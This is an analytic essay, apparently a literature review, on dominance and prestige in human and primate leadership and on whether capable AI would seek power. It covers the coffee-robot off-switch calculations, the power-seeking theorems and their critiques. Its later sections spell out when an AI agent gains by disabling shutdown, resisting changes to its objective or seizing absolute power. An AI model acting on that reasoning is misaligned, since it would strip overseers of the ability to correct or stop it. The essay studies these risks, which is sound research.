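Zeng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that dominant and aggressive behaviour predicts power. This is accurate but covers only half of the findings, and readers could easily conclude that nasty people get ahead. A better reading is that aggression can help a person gain power without the selfishness that usually accompanies it. Disagreeable people also did no worse than others, so workplaces were not very good at keeping them out of powerful positions.

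This study covers much more time than any laboratory experiment, and the stakes were real. But careers take place under employment law. Firms can dismiss people for threatening colleagues, and employees can quit, so the findings do not transfer easily to a place where a combative person could use violence and nobody could stop them.

### Do the most intelligent people lead?

More intelligent people are somewhat more likely to lead. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in some samples. They concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

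A correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership is weak. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the stronger leader about 59% of the time. In a group of five, the most intelligent member will be the top leader about 30% of the time, compared with 20% if intelligence made no difference.

Judge and colleagues found that leadership was more strongly related to intelligence as judged by other people than to intelligence as measured by a test. Seeming clever may help people become leaders more than being clever does. Or people may assume that their leaders are clever, much as rank raised prestige in the student groups.

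It may also be possible for a leader to be too intelligent. For *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers and asked people who worked with them to rate how they led. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

The psychologist Dean Simonton, one of the researchers, had predicted such a peak decades earlier. A leader needs to be clever enough to find good solutions, but followers also have to understand those solutions. He calculated that the ideal leader's intelligence would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, or about 18 IQ points if the group is as varied as the general population. A leader far above that might propose better plans but persuade fewer people to adopt them.

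The study only included people who were already managers, so it cannot show whether very intelligent people are less likely to become leaders. The ratings also described how managers seemed to lead, not how well their teams performed, so a very intelligent manager whom others find hard to understand could still get excellent results.

Dolan's puzzle experiment, described in the previous section, suggests that intelligence earns respect mostly when it helps others. This fits the quiz groups, whose members noticed who knew the answers. In both cases, though, people could follow what their partner or teammate said and judge whether it made sense.

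All these studies compare people whose abilities are fairly close. Even an exceptionally intelligent manager thinks in much the same way as everybody else, needs about as much sleep and can do only one person's work. None of the groups had a member who could reliably do things that the others could not check, so it is risky to extend Simonton's curve to a much larger gap in ability.

The curve falls because followers need to understand a leader's ideas before they accept them. Patients rarely understand why a surgeon cuts where she does, but they will follow her advice if they know her previous patients recovered. Someone far more capable than the rest of a group might gain much influence if others could see that person's results, but very little if they had to be convinced by their reasoning.

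## When leaders turn to coercion and what restrains them

A leader who attracts followers through skill can later use them to coerce other people, as some Melanesian Big Men did. According to Henrich and colleagues, a Big Man's main circle rarely exceeded 80 people, but he could extend his influence by giving away what his followers produced, which left others owing him favours. Psychologists have tested which leaders put their own rank before the group, and how followers respond.

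### Leaders who could lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which leaders had to choose between helping their group and protecting themselves. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), a review of this research, describes the set-up. Leaders directed a task, evaluated the other members and decided how much to pay them. In the stable condition, leaders knew they would keep the role. In the unstable condition, they heard that roles might change depending on everyone's performance. In a third condition, all members had equal authority and pay.

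Participants also rated statements about themselves. Some measured dominance motivation ("I like to give orders and get things going") and others measured prestige motivation ("I like to be admired for my achievements").

The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one group member was especially good at the task. In one experiment, the group had to build a puzzle, and the leader could make this expert the director, the builder or the timekeeper. Leaders with high dominance motivation tended to choose timekeeper. In another, too many people had turned up, and these leaders tended to send the expert away and keep someone fairly inept. In a third, they withheld most of the best clues from their group. They did these things only when they could lose their position. In most cases, leaders did what was good for the group.

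*On keeping your enemies close* reports three later experiments in which dominance-motivated leaders in an unstable position stayed near the expert. When they arranged the seats, they left about 5 inches between themselves and the expert, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals. Maner and Case think the leaders wanted to keep watch on a rival.

Other leaders of this kind tried to stop experts from making friends. They limited an expert's messages to other members, or put the expert in a separate room even though they knew the group would do better face to face. Alpha male chimpanzees similarly charge at two rivals who are grooming each other, before the pair can become allies. Leaders also gave a student of English literature a difficult maths task when a verbal task was available.

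Leaders with high prestige motivation generally gave experts influence and encouraged them to mix with the others. But prestige and dominance motivation tend to go together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.65 in these experiments, and the analyses estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. Someone who craves admiration is therefore likely to want control as well, and few real leaders will be as public-spirited as the results for prestige alone suggest.

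Wanting admiration can also make people worse leaders. Prestige-motivated leaders dropped their own first choice and went along with the group's opinion when followers could see the decision, but not when it was private.

Maner and Case conclude that insecure power corrupts more than absolute power does, but the experiments support a narrower claim. Leaders with secure positions had no reason to hold back an expert, so the experiments could not reveal much about what secure leaders do when they can gain from mistreating people. A tyrant with no rivals, for example, may leave talented subordinates alone and still take most of the food.

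People motivated by dominance also act selfishly before they have power. In further experiments where the group had no leader yet but anyone might become one, these members preferred an unstable hierarchy, disrupted communication and spread negative gossip about others, even though this could harm the group.

The selfish behaviour disappeared when the leader's group was competing against another group, and leaders treated the expert as an ally instead of a threat. They may have decided that they needed the expert to win, or they may have felt more loyal to their own side.

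All these experiments come from Maner's own laboratory, and no independent team seems to have published an attempt to replicate them. Researchers have questioned the replicability of a different method, in which participants recall a time when they had power. Experiments by the psychologist Galinsky and co-authors found that its effects could shrink or reverse when the memory was hard to retrieve. Maner and Mead gave people an actual role, so those doubts do not directly affect their results. But the leaders in their experiments had not earned the role, and most of the tactics these leaders used were far milder than violence. The experiments show how some people protect a rank they already hold, but they did not track whether people who gained rank through admiration later turned to force.

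### Boehm's account of levelling

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that small human groups control would-be rulers by acting together, a practice called levelling. People may start by criticising or mocking someone who gives too many orders. If that fails, they may disobey, move away, expel the person or even kill him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because those who would otherwise be subordinate jointly dominate anyone who tries to rule them. This equality depends on threats, even if the group seldom carries them out.

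*Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2024) reports that Boehm's 1993 analysis of 48 small-scale societies found evidence of collective action to remove an overly dominant leader in 80% of cases. Boehm also suggested that dominance may have been the first behaviour that human groups firmly outlawed, and so the starting point of morality.

Groups may keep a member from rising above the others before that member has tried to rule anybody. Henrich and colleagues mention hunters in the Kalahari whose companions insult the meat they bring home, to "cool" their hearts. These hunters share arrowheads, and credit for a kill goes to the arrowhead's owner instead of the person who shot the animal. A hunter who succeeds more than a couple of times in a row may stop hunting for a while to avoid envy.

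Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, argues that people resist coercion much more than prestige. In many foraging societies, a good hunter's family gets no larger share of the meat, but others still respect the hunter's skill. On this view, levelling limits what prestigious people can own rather than how much others admire them. The Kalahari insults fit this view less well because they target the hunter's pride.

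Other primates also form coalitions against dominant animals, but Cheng describes human coalitions as larger, longer-lasting and more effective. Weapons reduce the advantage of strength and language makes it easier to plan, so a few armed people may be able to defeat a bully who could beat any one of them alone.

### How equal were foragers?

Boehm gives evidence that groups resist domination, but this does not establish that they usually succeed. When a group tries to remove a domineering leader, someone has already managed to become one. Cheng notes that people who can inflict harm gain deference even in the most egalitarian societies, as strong Tsimane men do in disputes. Garfield (2025) adds that in every human society, most people defer to leaders in at least some contexts, and that these leaders may exploit their position.

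Researchers also disagree about how early humans gained rank. Maner and Case think human rank depended almost exclusively on prestige until the end of the last ice age, and that dominance became a good strategy again only after people took up farming. Cheng thinks both kinds of rank may have existed in all ancestral societies. Studies of modern foragers cannot settle this, because their lives may differ from those of people 20,000 years ago.

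Some foragers may be equal mainly because they have little worth seizing. Ronay (2025), in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, points out that the Hadza of Tanzania share food as insurance against failed hunts and have to carry their possessions when they move. The Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela grow root crops but depend for protein on game concentrated around certain river bends. Ronay argues that dominance is more useful to the Yanomamö because a group can seize and hold those bends. If so, levelling may work best where a would-be ruler has little to gain.

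### Three experiments on rebellion

Ronay and colleagues tested collective opposition in three studies with 1,246 people in total. In the first, 352 students at a Dutch university formed 58 groups and played the executives of an advertising firm. The managing partner wanted a merger, and the others could bargain with each other before voting in secret. The researchers gave the leader's role to students who scored clearly higher on one motive, dominance or prestige, than on the other.

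Each additional point of dominance motivation on a seven-point scale was associated with about a third of an additional vote against the merger. This is only weak evidence of rebellion, because rejecting a leader's plan is different from removing the leader, and the students' assigned roles gave them other reasons to vote as they did.

In the second study, 400 online workers read a note from a supposed team leader called Anton, who either threatened to remove people whose work was not good enough or offered to help them. Workers who read the threatening note trusted Anton less and were more interested in messaging their teammates about him. Replacing him required all three workers to agree, and if they failed, he would learn who had opposed him. The desire to replace him still averaged 4.25 out of 7 after the threatening note, compared with 2.00 after the helpful one.

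The messages workers received probably widened that gap. Before giving their final answer, those with the threatening Anton saw a supposed teammate complain about his attitude, while the others saw a friendly message about working together. The difference in trust is better evidence because the researchers measured it before any messages arrived.

The third study paired 494 people as followers in an investment game. In each of seven rounds, the leader would receive ten tokens and each follower three. The computer would triple whatever they put into a common pot and divide it equally in four rounds, while the leader would decide how to divide it in the other three. Followers read a description of their leader, talked to each other online for five minutes and then chose whether to accept him, reject him, send him a message or leave the group. If only one of them rejected him, he would stay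 and could punish that person.

Both followers rejected the leader in 27 of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, and in none of the 118 pairs with a prestigious one. In 22 of those 27 pairs, the followers had explicitly agreed in the chat to do so. One follower in another pair decided it was best to "leave things be" because neither could be sure the other would keep a promise. That fear was reasonable, since five people across the study were left voting alone when their partner broke an agreement.

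People seem willing to take some risk to remove a domineering leader, but about four-fifths of the pairs that had such a leader did not remove him. The leader was also fictional, and the experiment ended before he could do anything to the participants.

Another problem, more important for the question of skilled leaders who turn to force, is that followers never chose between two equally skilled leaders, one of whom used threats. The prestigious leader was described as intelligent, skilled and considerate, while the description of the dominant leader emphasised his authority and his use of reward and punishment. Ronay and colleagues found that doubts about the dominant leader's integrity and goodwill explained the distrust better than doubts about his ability. This suggests, but does not prove, that skill alone would not have prevented the distrust.

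The chat helped followers because neither wanted to oppose the leader alone, and gossip is a fairly safe way to find out whether someone else agrees. A leader who prevents gossip can make rebellion much harder without threatening anybody, and some of the insecure leaders in Maner's laboratory did limit messages.

### How copying a leader can spread cooperation

The model that Henrich and colleagues use to explain generosity in admired leaders also shows when cooperation spreads among followers. Each member of a group can cooperate, at a personal cost c, to produce a benefit b that all n members share equally. A cooperator gets back only b/n. If that is less than c, the cooperator loses by cooperating, however much it helps the others.

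The leader acts first. Each follower copies the leader with probability p and otherwise does what they learned in childhood. The next generation tends to copy adults who did well. Cooperation should die out, because people who contribute nothing still get their share of the benefit.

Copying can prevent this by making members of the same group behave alike. The chance that two followers have both copied the leader is p × p, so cooperators more often end up with other cooperators and share in what they produce. In a very large group, cooperation spreads when

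bp² > c

Suppose cooperating has a cost of 1 and produces a benefit (b) of 3. If the probability that followers copy the leader (p) is 0.7, bp² is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, which is more than the cost, so cooperation spreads. If p is 0.5, bp² is only 0.75 and cooperation dies out. When p is below about 0.2, cooperation can survive only in groups of fewer than about five people, and only if it is very productive.

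The leader's condition is easier to meet. In a large group, a leader who cooperates gains about bp from followers who copy them, so cooperating benefits the leader when bp > c. If the benefit (b) is 3, followers copy half the time (p = 0.5) and the cost (c) is 1, the leader gains 1.5 for a cost of 1. But if genes that make leaders generous also make ordinary followers more generous, many people bear the cost for each leader who benefits, so natural selection favours such genes mainly in small groups.

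In the model, the spread of cooperation also depends on whether followers keep the behaviour they copy. If s is the chance that they keep it, the similarity between followers in a large group falls from p² to sp². If people cooperate only while a feared leader is watching, s is zero and cooperation cannot spread over generations in a large group.

That conclusion depends on what Henrich and colleagues left out of their model. It has no punishment, so it cannot rule out that a ruler could keep people cooperating by force. In the model, followers also copy selfish leaders as readily as generous ones, and leaders do not compete for followers.

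Henrich and colleagues discuss an experiment that supports part of the argument. Players took a trivia quiz, and some received gold stars and applause, supposedly for doing well but actually at random. Pairs of players then chose, one after the other, whether to cooperate for money. Starred players cooperated 55% of the time when they went first, but only 13% when they went second. Players without stars cooperated 33% of the time when they went first. Pairs earned 80% more when the starred player went first. Admiration seemed to make people more generous only when someone could follow their example, so a leader who no longer needs to set an example may have less reason to be generous.

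### Conditions that favour coercion or deference

Whether a leader gains from coercion depends partly on what they can take. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with meat. Ronay suggests that male chimpanzees use aggression to control food partly because it grows in patches they can defend, while bonobos' food is more evenly spread. Knowledge is not rival, because a teacher still has it after the lesson. But only one person can hold the top position, which may be why insecure leaders hoarded clues they could have shared without losing them.

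If a leader were far more able than the others, the leader might have little to lose by coercing them, because they could not retaliate and would have little that the leader needed. But coercion could also be unnecessary, if the others were glad to follow or the leader could get everything he or she wanted without them. No study of primates or people has tested a gap in ability that large, so the last row of the table is mostly conjecture.

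| Condition | Favours coercion | Favours voluntary deference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the good is rival | One individual can seize and hold it | Sharing it costs little, or nobody can hoard it | Moderate. Ronay compares chimpanzees with bonobos and the Yanomamö with the Hadza, but each pair differs in other ways too. |
| Cost of retaliation | Others can do the leader little harm | Others can seriously harm the leader | Moderate. The hawk-dove model predicts this, and Cheng argues that weapons help people resist, but direct tests on humans are scarce. |
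| Whether subordinates can combine | They cannot talk or trust each other | They can plan together | Fairly good. Surbeck and colleagues link coalitions to female power in bonobos, and most of the successful rebels in Ronay and colleagues' third study had agreed in advance. |
| Whether they can leave | Leaving is impossible or very costly | They can easily join another group | Little. Zeng and colleagues expect this effect, but Ronay and colleagues let all followers leave, so they could not test it. |
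| Whether the leader still needs them | The leader can do without their help | The leader depends on their skill or goodwill | Moderate. Dominant vervets kept their distance from a food provider they needed, and Maner and Mead's leaders stopped holding experts back when a rival group appeared. |
| Size of the gap in ability | Possibly a very large gap, if it removes the other restraints | A smaller gap, if followers can judge the leader's ideas or results | Little for moderate gaps, where the study of managers by Antonakis and colleagues is only indirect evidence. None for very large gaps. |

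## Whether a capable machine needs a drive to dominate

Natural selection gave apes, monkeys and humans much of their interest in rank. Zador and LeCun think this makes primates a poor guide to how machines will behave. Their critics reply that a machine might take control from people without seeking rank, because control would help it achieve some other goal.

### The argument from evolution

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not give it the drive to do so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

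1. Intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Humans want to dominate each other because natural selection gave their ancestors instincts for survival and competition.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop such instincts.
4. Therefore, AI systems will not want to dominate people unless somebody makes them want to.

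The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He thought people who feared AI were projecting alpha-male psychology onto intelligence, and he wondered why they never imagined AI developing along female lines, good at solving problems but with no wish to take over. Zador and LeCun likewise suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

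The Decoder's *'Apex species'* describes a later social media post in which LeCun accepted that AI would overtake humans in every domain. He still expected humans to remain the "apex species", which sets the agenda. He pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and said developers would design AI to be like a brilliant employee with no desire to dominate. According to ThePrint, he said at the 2026 conference in India that machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired that desire into them, and that people would not do so.

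Many people who fear AI accept the first premise, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis, a version of that premise, holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. LeCun's remark about companies also fits the weak link between intelligence and leadership, although that link was measured among people of fairly similar ability.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is much weaker. Natural selection produced a drive to dominate in primates, but other processes, such as training, might also produce one. Even a machine without the drive might try to control people for some other reason.

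### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave such a reason in a public discussion of the article on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of shutdown, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

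In Russell's version the button always works. The example becomes more realistic if interfering can go wrong. Suppose that delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and that somebody will switch the robot off first with probability p. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect a reward of 1 − p. Suppose also that an attempt to disable the switch fails with probability r, which ends the task, and otherwise removes all risk of shutdown. The robot can then expect 1 − r, so disabling the switch pays when

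1 − r > 1 − p, or more simply r < p

If the chance of shutdown is 5% and attempts to disable the switch fail 2% of the time, the robot's expected payoff is 0.98 from trying to disable the switch and 0.95 from leaving it alone. If attempts fail 10% of the time, the robot should leave the switch alone.

Neither the calculation nor the hawk-dove game includes a drive to dominate. Animals do not do such calculations, but natural selection favoured drives that made them act roughly as if they did. An agent that can do the calculation itself does not need the drive. The robot would be seeking power but not status, because it has no use for anyone's deference once the coffee is secured.

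### Safeguards, retaliation and weak goals

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in staying on would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. This is true for one cup, but less reassuring for a long task. Suppose the robot has to fetch 100 cups, with a 1% chance before each that somebody switches it off permanently. It will deliver about 63 cups on average if it leaves the switch alone, and all 100 if it successfully disables the switch at the start. Trying to disable the switch therefore delivers more cups on average as long as the attempt has less than about a 37% chance of failing, compared with 1% for a single cup.

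His main answer was that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. In the coffee example, a safeguard could be a penalty for interfering with the switch. If the robot had a method that never failed, a penalty worth just over a hundredth of a cup would stop it from interfering during the single-cup task. For the 100-cup task, the penalty would need to be worth more than 37 cups. Designers could still easily set a penalty that large, but they would have to know which actions to penalize, because a robot that loses reward for touching the switch might lock the door instead.

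Russell doubted that designers could foresee every such case. He pointed out that Facebook had once built its platform to maximize clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective. LeCun thought the example supported his view, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people, since engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. But correction works only if the machine allows it. The coffee robot has a reason to resist, because it may stop fetching coffee if its objective changes.

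Some newer evidence favours LeCun. Russell has also imagined a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving everybody tumours and testing drugs on them. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would consider this plan if it were a superintelligent computer with the same aim. It refused, on the grounds that the goal was to save lives and reduce suffering. Language models evidently do not interpret instructions as literally as the coffee robot does. However, a model's answer to a question is only weak evidence of what it would do as an agent able to carry out the plan.

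Zador objected that attacking humans is dangerous because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so killing people would rarely be the best way to get coffee delivered. This danger makes r larger in the calculation. It gives a weak machine a good reason to leave people alone, just as the risk of injury restrains a weak animal, but r would be much smaller for a machine that could act unnoticed. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people are trying to avoid.

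LeCun also claimed that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would always beat it if the two had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. He gave no evidence that specialized machines have this advantage outside narrow tasks. The defending machine's goals might also be badly designed.

LeCun argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, and cited the lack of domination among orangutans as evidence. But orangutans do have dominance relationships, and instrumental goals can be strong. A parent who needs money for a child's operation may go to extraordinary lengths to get it, even though the money is only a means. How hard an agent pursues a means should depend on how much it values the end and how much the means would help.

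The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarize the discussion, suspected that the two sides differed partly over how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, but that Russell was not, because humanity's existence was at stake. LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That description no longer fits well now that agents plan and act over many steps.

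Alexander Turner, a researcher who was then trying to formalize Russell's point, found the debate confused. Russell had described one case in which disabling a human was the best plan. Zador had compared this plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural answer. Neither had calculated how common such cases are. Turner thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the agent's environment and what people believe about its goals.

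### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies this question with a standard reinforcement learning model. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count toward the agent's total. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that makes this total as high as possible.

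They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

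For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, and it rises further with more options.

To find out what is best under "most" goals, the researchers take a set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If all four rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles, so avoiding it is best in the other three quarters. With 1,000 such states, shutdown would be best in only one shuffle in 1,000.

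The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated environments. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

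This answers the charge that worries about power-seeking only project human instincts onto machines, since the mathematics does not depend on such instincts. But the theorems apply to agents that always choose perfectly in finite environments they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results to some agents that do not choose perfectly. Turner came to think that focusing on optimal policies had been a serious mistake.

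### Counting goals and predicting them

Thorstad objects that these theorems concern avoiding shutdown, not taking power from humanity. An agent that wants to save whales can do more for them while it is switched on, but that does not give it a reason to take power from people.

He also asks what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this gives developers an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in all these states is much the same as being switched off. The second answer is more plausible, and if it is right, the number of states an agent can reach reveals little about what it will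 do.

Thorstad's most important objection is that counting goals does not show how likely each one is. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of shuffling his values among them would make him a criminal. But his upbringing did not assign his values at random, so he was not lucky to turn out law-abiding. Training does not assign an AI agent's goals at random either. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the theorems alone, but it does not show that training will produce good goals.

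In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia gets her desires at random. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only desire were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

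Gallow shows that in a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, she is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average over several outcomes, some good and some bad for her, so that option is less likely to be either the best or the worst. The resulting bias can be small. In one example with three options, her chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

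Gallow also finds a bias towards options that leave more choices for later, which makes his results less different from Turner's than they first seem. Suppose ten complete plans are equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with earning money. There is then a 90% chance that the best plan begins with earning money, even though no single plan is more likely to be best than another. However, keeping choices open can leave more to chance. In comments on the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he did not know which of these biases would be stronger in a particular case.

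His remaining bias is towards keeping the same desires, since an agent with new desires will probably stop pursuing its old ones. Even this is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals.

### When an agent would take risks for power

Tarsney replied in 2025 to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He defends the limited claim that if one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first, and may accept some risk to get it.

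Real options are seldom so easy to compare. Suppose one option lets an agent rule out any one of four outcomes and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50% and leaves the others at about 17% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first option, which guarantees a result it is happy with, while the second gives it only an 83% chance of one. If the agent likes only one outcome, it should choose the second, because a 50% chance of that outcome is better than 33%. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

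Absolute power is different, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can get whatever it wants. Tarsney thinks that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. The coffee calculation shows why. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1, and an attempt to gain absolute power leads either to that outcome or to one worth 0. An agent that expects 0.9 without trying should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%, while one that expects 0.1 should make it if its chance is above 10%.

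Tarsney accepts that his results may reveal little about what AI agents will do in a world where many agents limit one another and nobody can come close to absolute power. He also leaves open whether developers will find it hard to give agents good goals, and whether some agents might be averse to seeking power. He therefore answers the claim that power has no general appeal, but not Thorstad's point that real agents do not get their goals at random.

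### Displacing others without outranking them

Most of the primate evidence concerns rank within a group. A male chimpanzee who becomes alpha still lives with the others and relies on some of them as allies. Conflict between species can occur without any contest for rank. People have cleared forests where chimpanzees and orangutans live because they wanted land for crops and timber to sell, not because they wanted the apes to submit to them.

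Humans thus gained enormous power over other apes without seeking status among them. Gallow quotes a similar point from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI could use people's atoms for something else without hating or loving them. If a machine displaced humans in this way, the outcome would be the same whether or not it had wanted to dominate them.

LeCun mixes these two kinds of conflict in his "apex species" post. His remarks about bosses and clever employees concern rank within an organisation, but his prediction concerns humans and machines. The Decoder also reports a more relevant claim, that AI would not be built to compete with humans for the same resources. Whether this holds depends on what people ask AI to do, because a very large task might require land, electricity and computers that people want for other purposes.

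Power becomes a source of conflict only when agents want different things. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, yet none loses anything because the others have it too. Even agents that disagree may stop well short of destroying each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

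Humans displaced apes without seeking rank among them, so one species can displace another without that motive, but this does not establish how likely AI is to do the same. Humans evolved to want food and children, which gave them a use for more land. Apes had no influence over what humans wanted, whereas developers have at least some influence over their machines' goals.

### When an analogy counts as evidence

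Primate behavior is evidence about AI only to the extent that the same cause operates in both. Suppose all the trees in an orchard lean east. If the wind bent them, a new tree planted there will probably lean east too, but if the farmer tied them to sloping stakes, their lean gives no reason to expect the same of a tree without a stake.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose somebody starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that capable AI agents will try to dominate people. They then learn that capable apes often coerce their companions.

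All the numbers in this example are invented. If the same cause operates in apes and AI, suppose that the evidence from apes has a probability of 0.9 if the claim about AI is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the causes are unrelated, the evidence has a probability of 0.6 either way. The result then depends on how likely it is that the cause is shared:

| Chance that the cause is shared | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability of the evidence if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the claim |
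|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 25% |

Each additional species would change these results by less than a factor of 3, because much of the evidence overlaps. Chimpanzees, baboons and macaques are related and compete for similar reasons, so if AI lacks the cause of coercion in one of them, it probably lacks the cause in the others too.

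Any agent that plans ahead, wants something and might lose it to others could have reason to weigh the benefits of coercion against the risk of retaliation. This could be true of AI agents even though they do not fight over mates or inherit rank from their mothers. We may therefore learn more about AI from the logic of the hawk-dove game than from the rivalries of particular chimpanzees.

If chimpanzee behaviour is weak evidence about AI because machines did not evolve, then seemingly reassuring examples from other animals are weak evidence for the same reason. This applies to the female Asian elephants that Zador and LeCun mention, which cooperate without a clear dominance hierarchy.

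## How training could create a motive for status

The processes that produce AI systems favour some behaviours over others, as evolution did in primates. An interest in rank or approval could come from competition between systems, from training that rewards pleasing a judge, or from learning to write like people who care about status. These processes differ from primate evolution, so any motive they produced might not resemble an ape's.

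### Competition between AI systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. A system is selfish in this sense if it spreads in ways that harm people, whether or not it intends to. Companies and governments want to beat their rivals, so they adopt the most effective agents available and let them make more and more decisions. An agent that will break a rule when doing so helps it reach a goal has more options than one that never will, so it should sometimes achieve more. Developers then copy and build on the successful agents.

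The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that natural selection does not require genes or bodies. Like Hendrycks, they start from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which AI development appears to meet:

| Condition | How AI development meets it | How it differs from typical evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Many developers build many different systems | Engineers introduce many differences on purpose, sometimes in large leaps |
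| Differential fitness: some kinds leave more copies than others | Developers keep, copy and extend successful systems and drop others | People do the choosing, with some idea of what they want |
| Heredity: offspring resemble their parents | New systems reuse the designs and data of older ones | Developers also borrow from rivals, so family lines get tangled |

Knowing that a process meets these conditions tells us little about which traits will spread. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) shows that a single mathematical framework covers natural selection and most learning algorithms, including the standard methods for training neural networks. Many of those algorithms produce nothing anyone would call selfish.

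Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". His three conditions can hold whoever or whatever does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them too. But his prediction of selfishness relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody decides which individuals reproduce. When people control reproduction, biologists call it domestication. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Other breeders produced fighting dogs, so domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. An army could likewise select AI systems for lethality.

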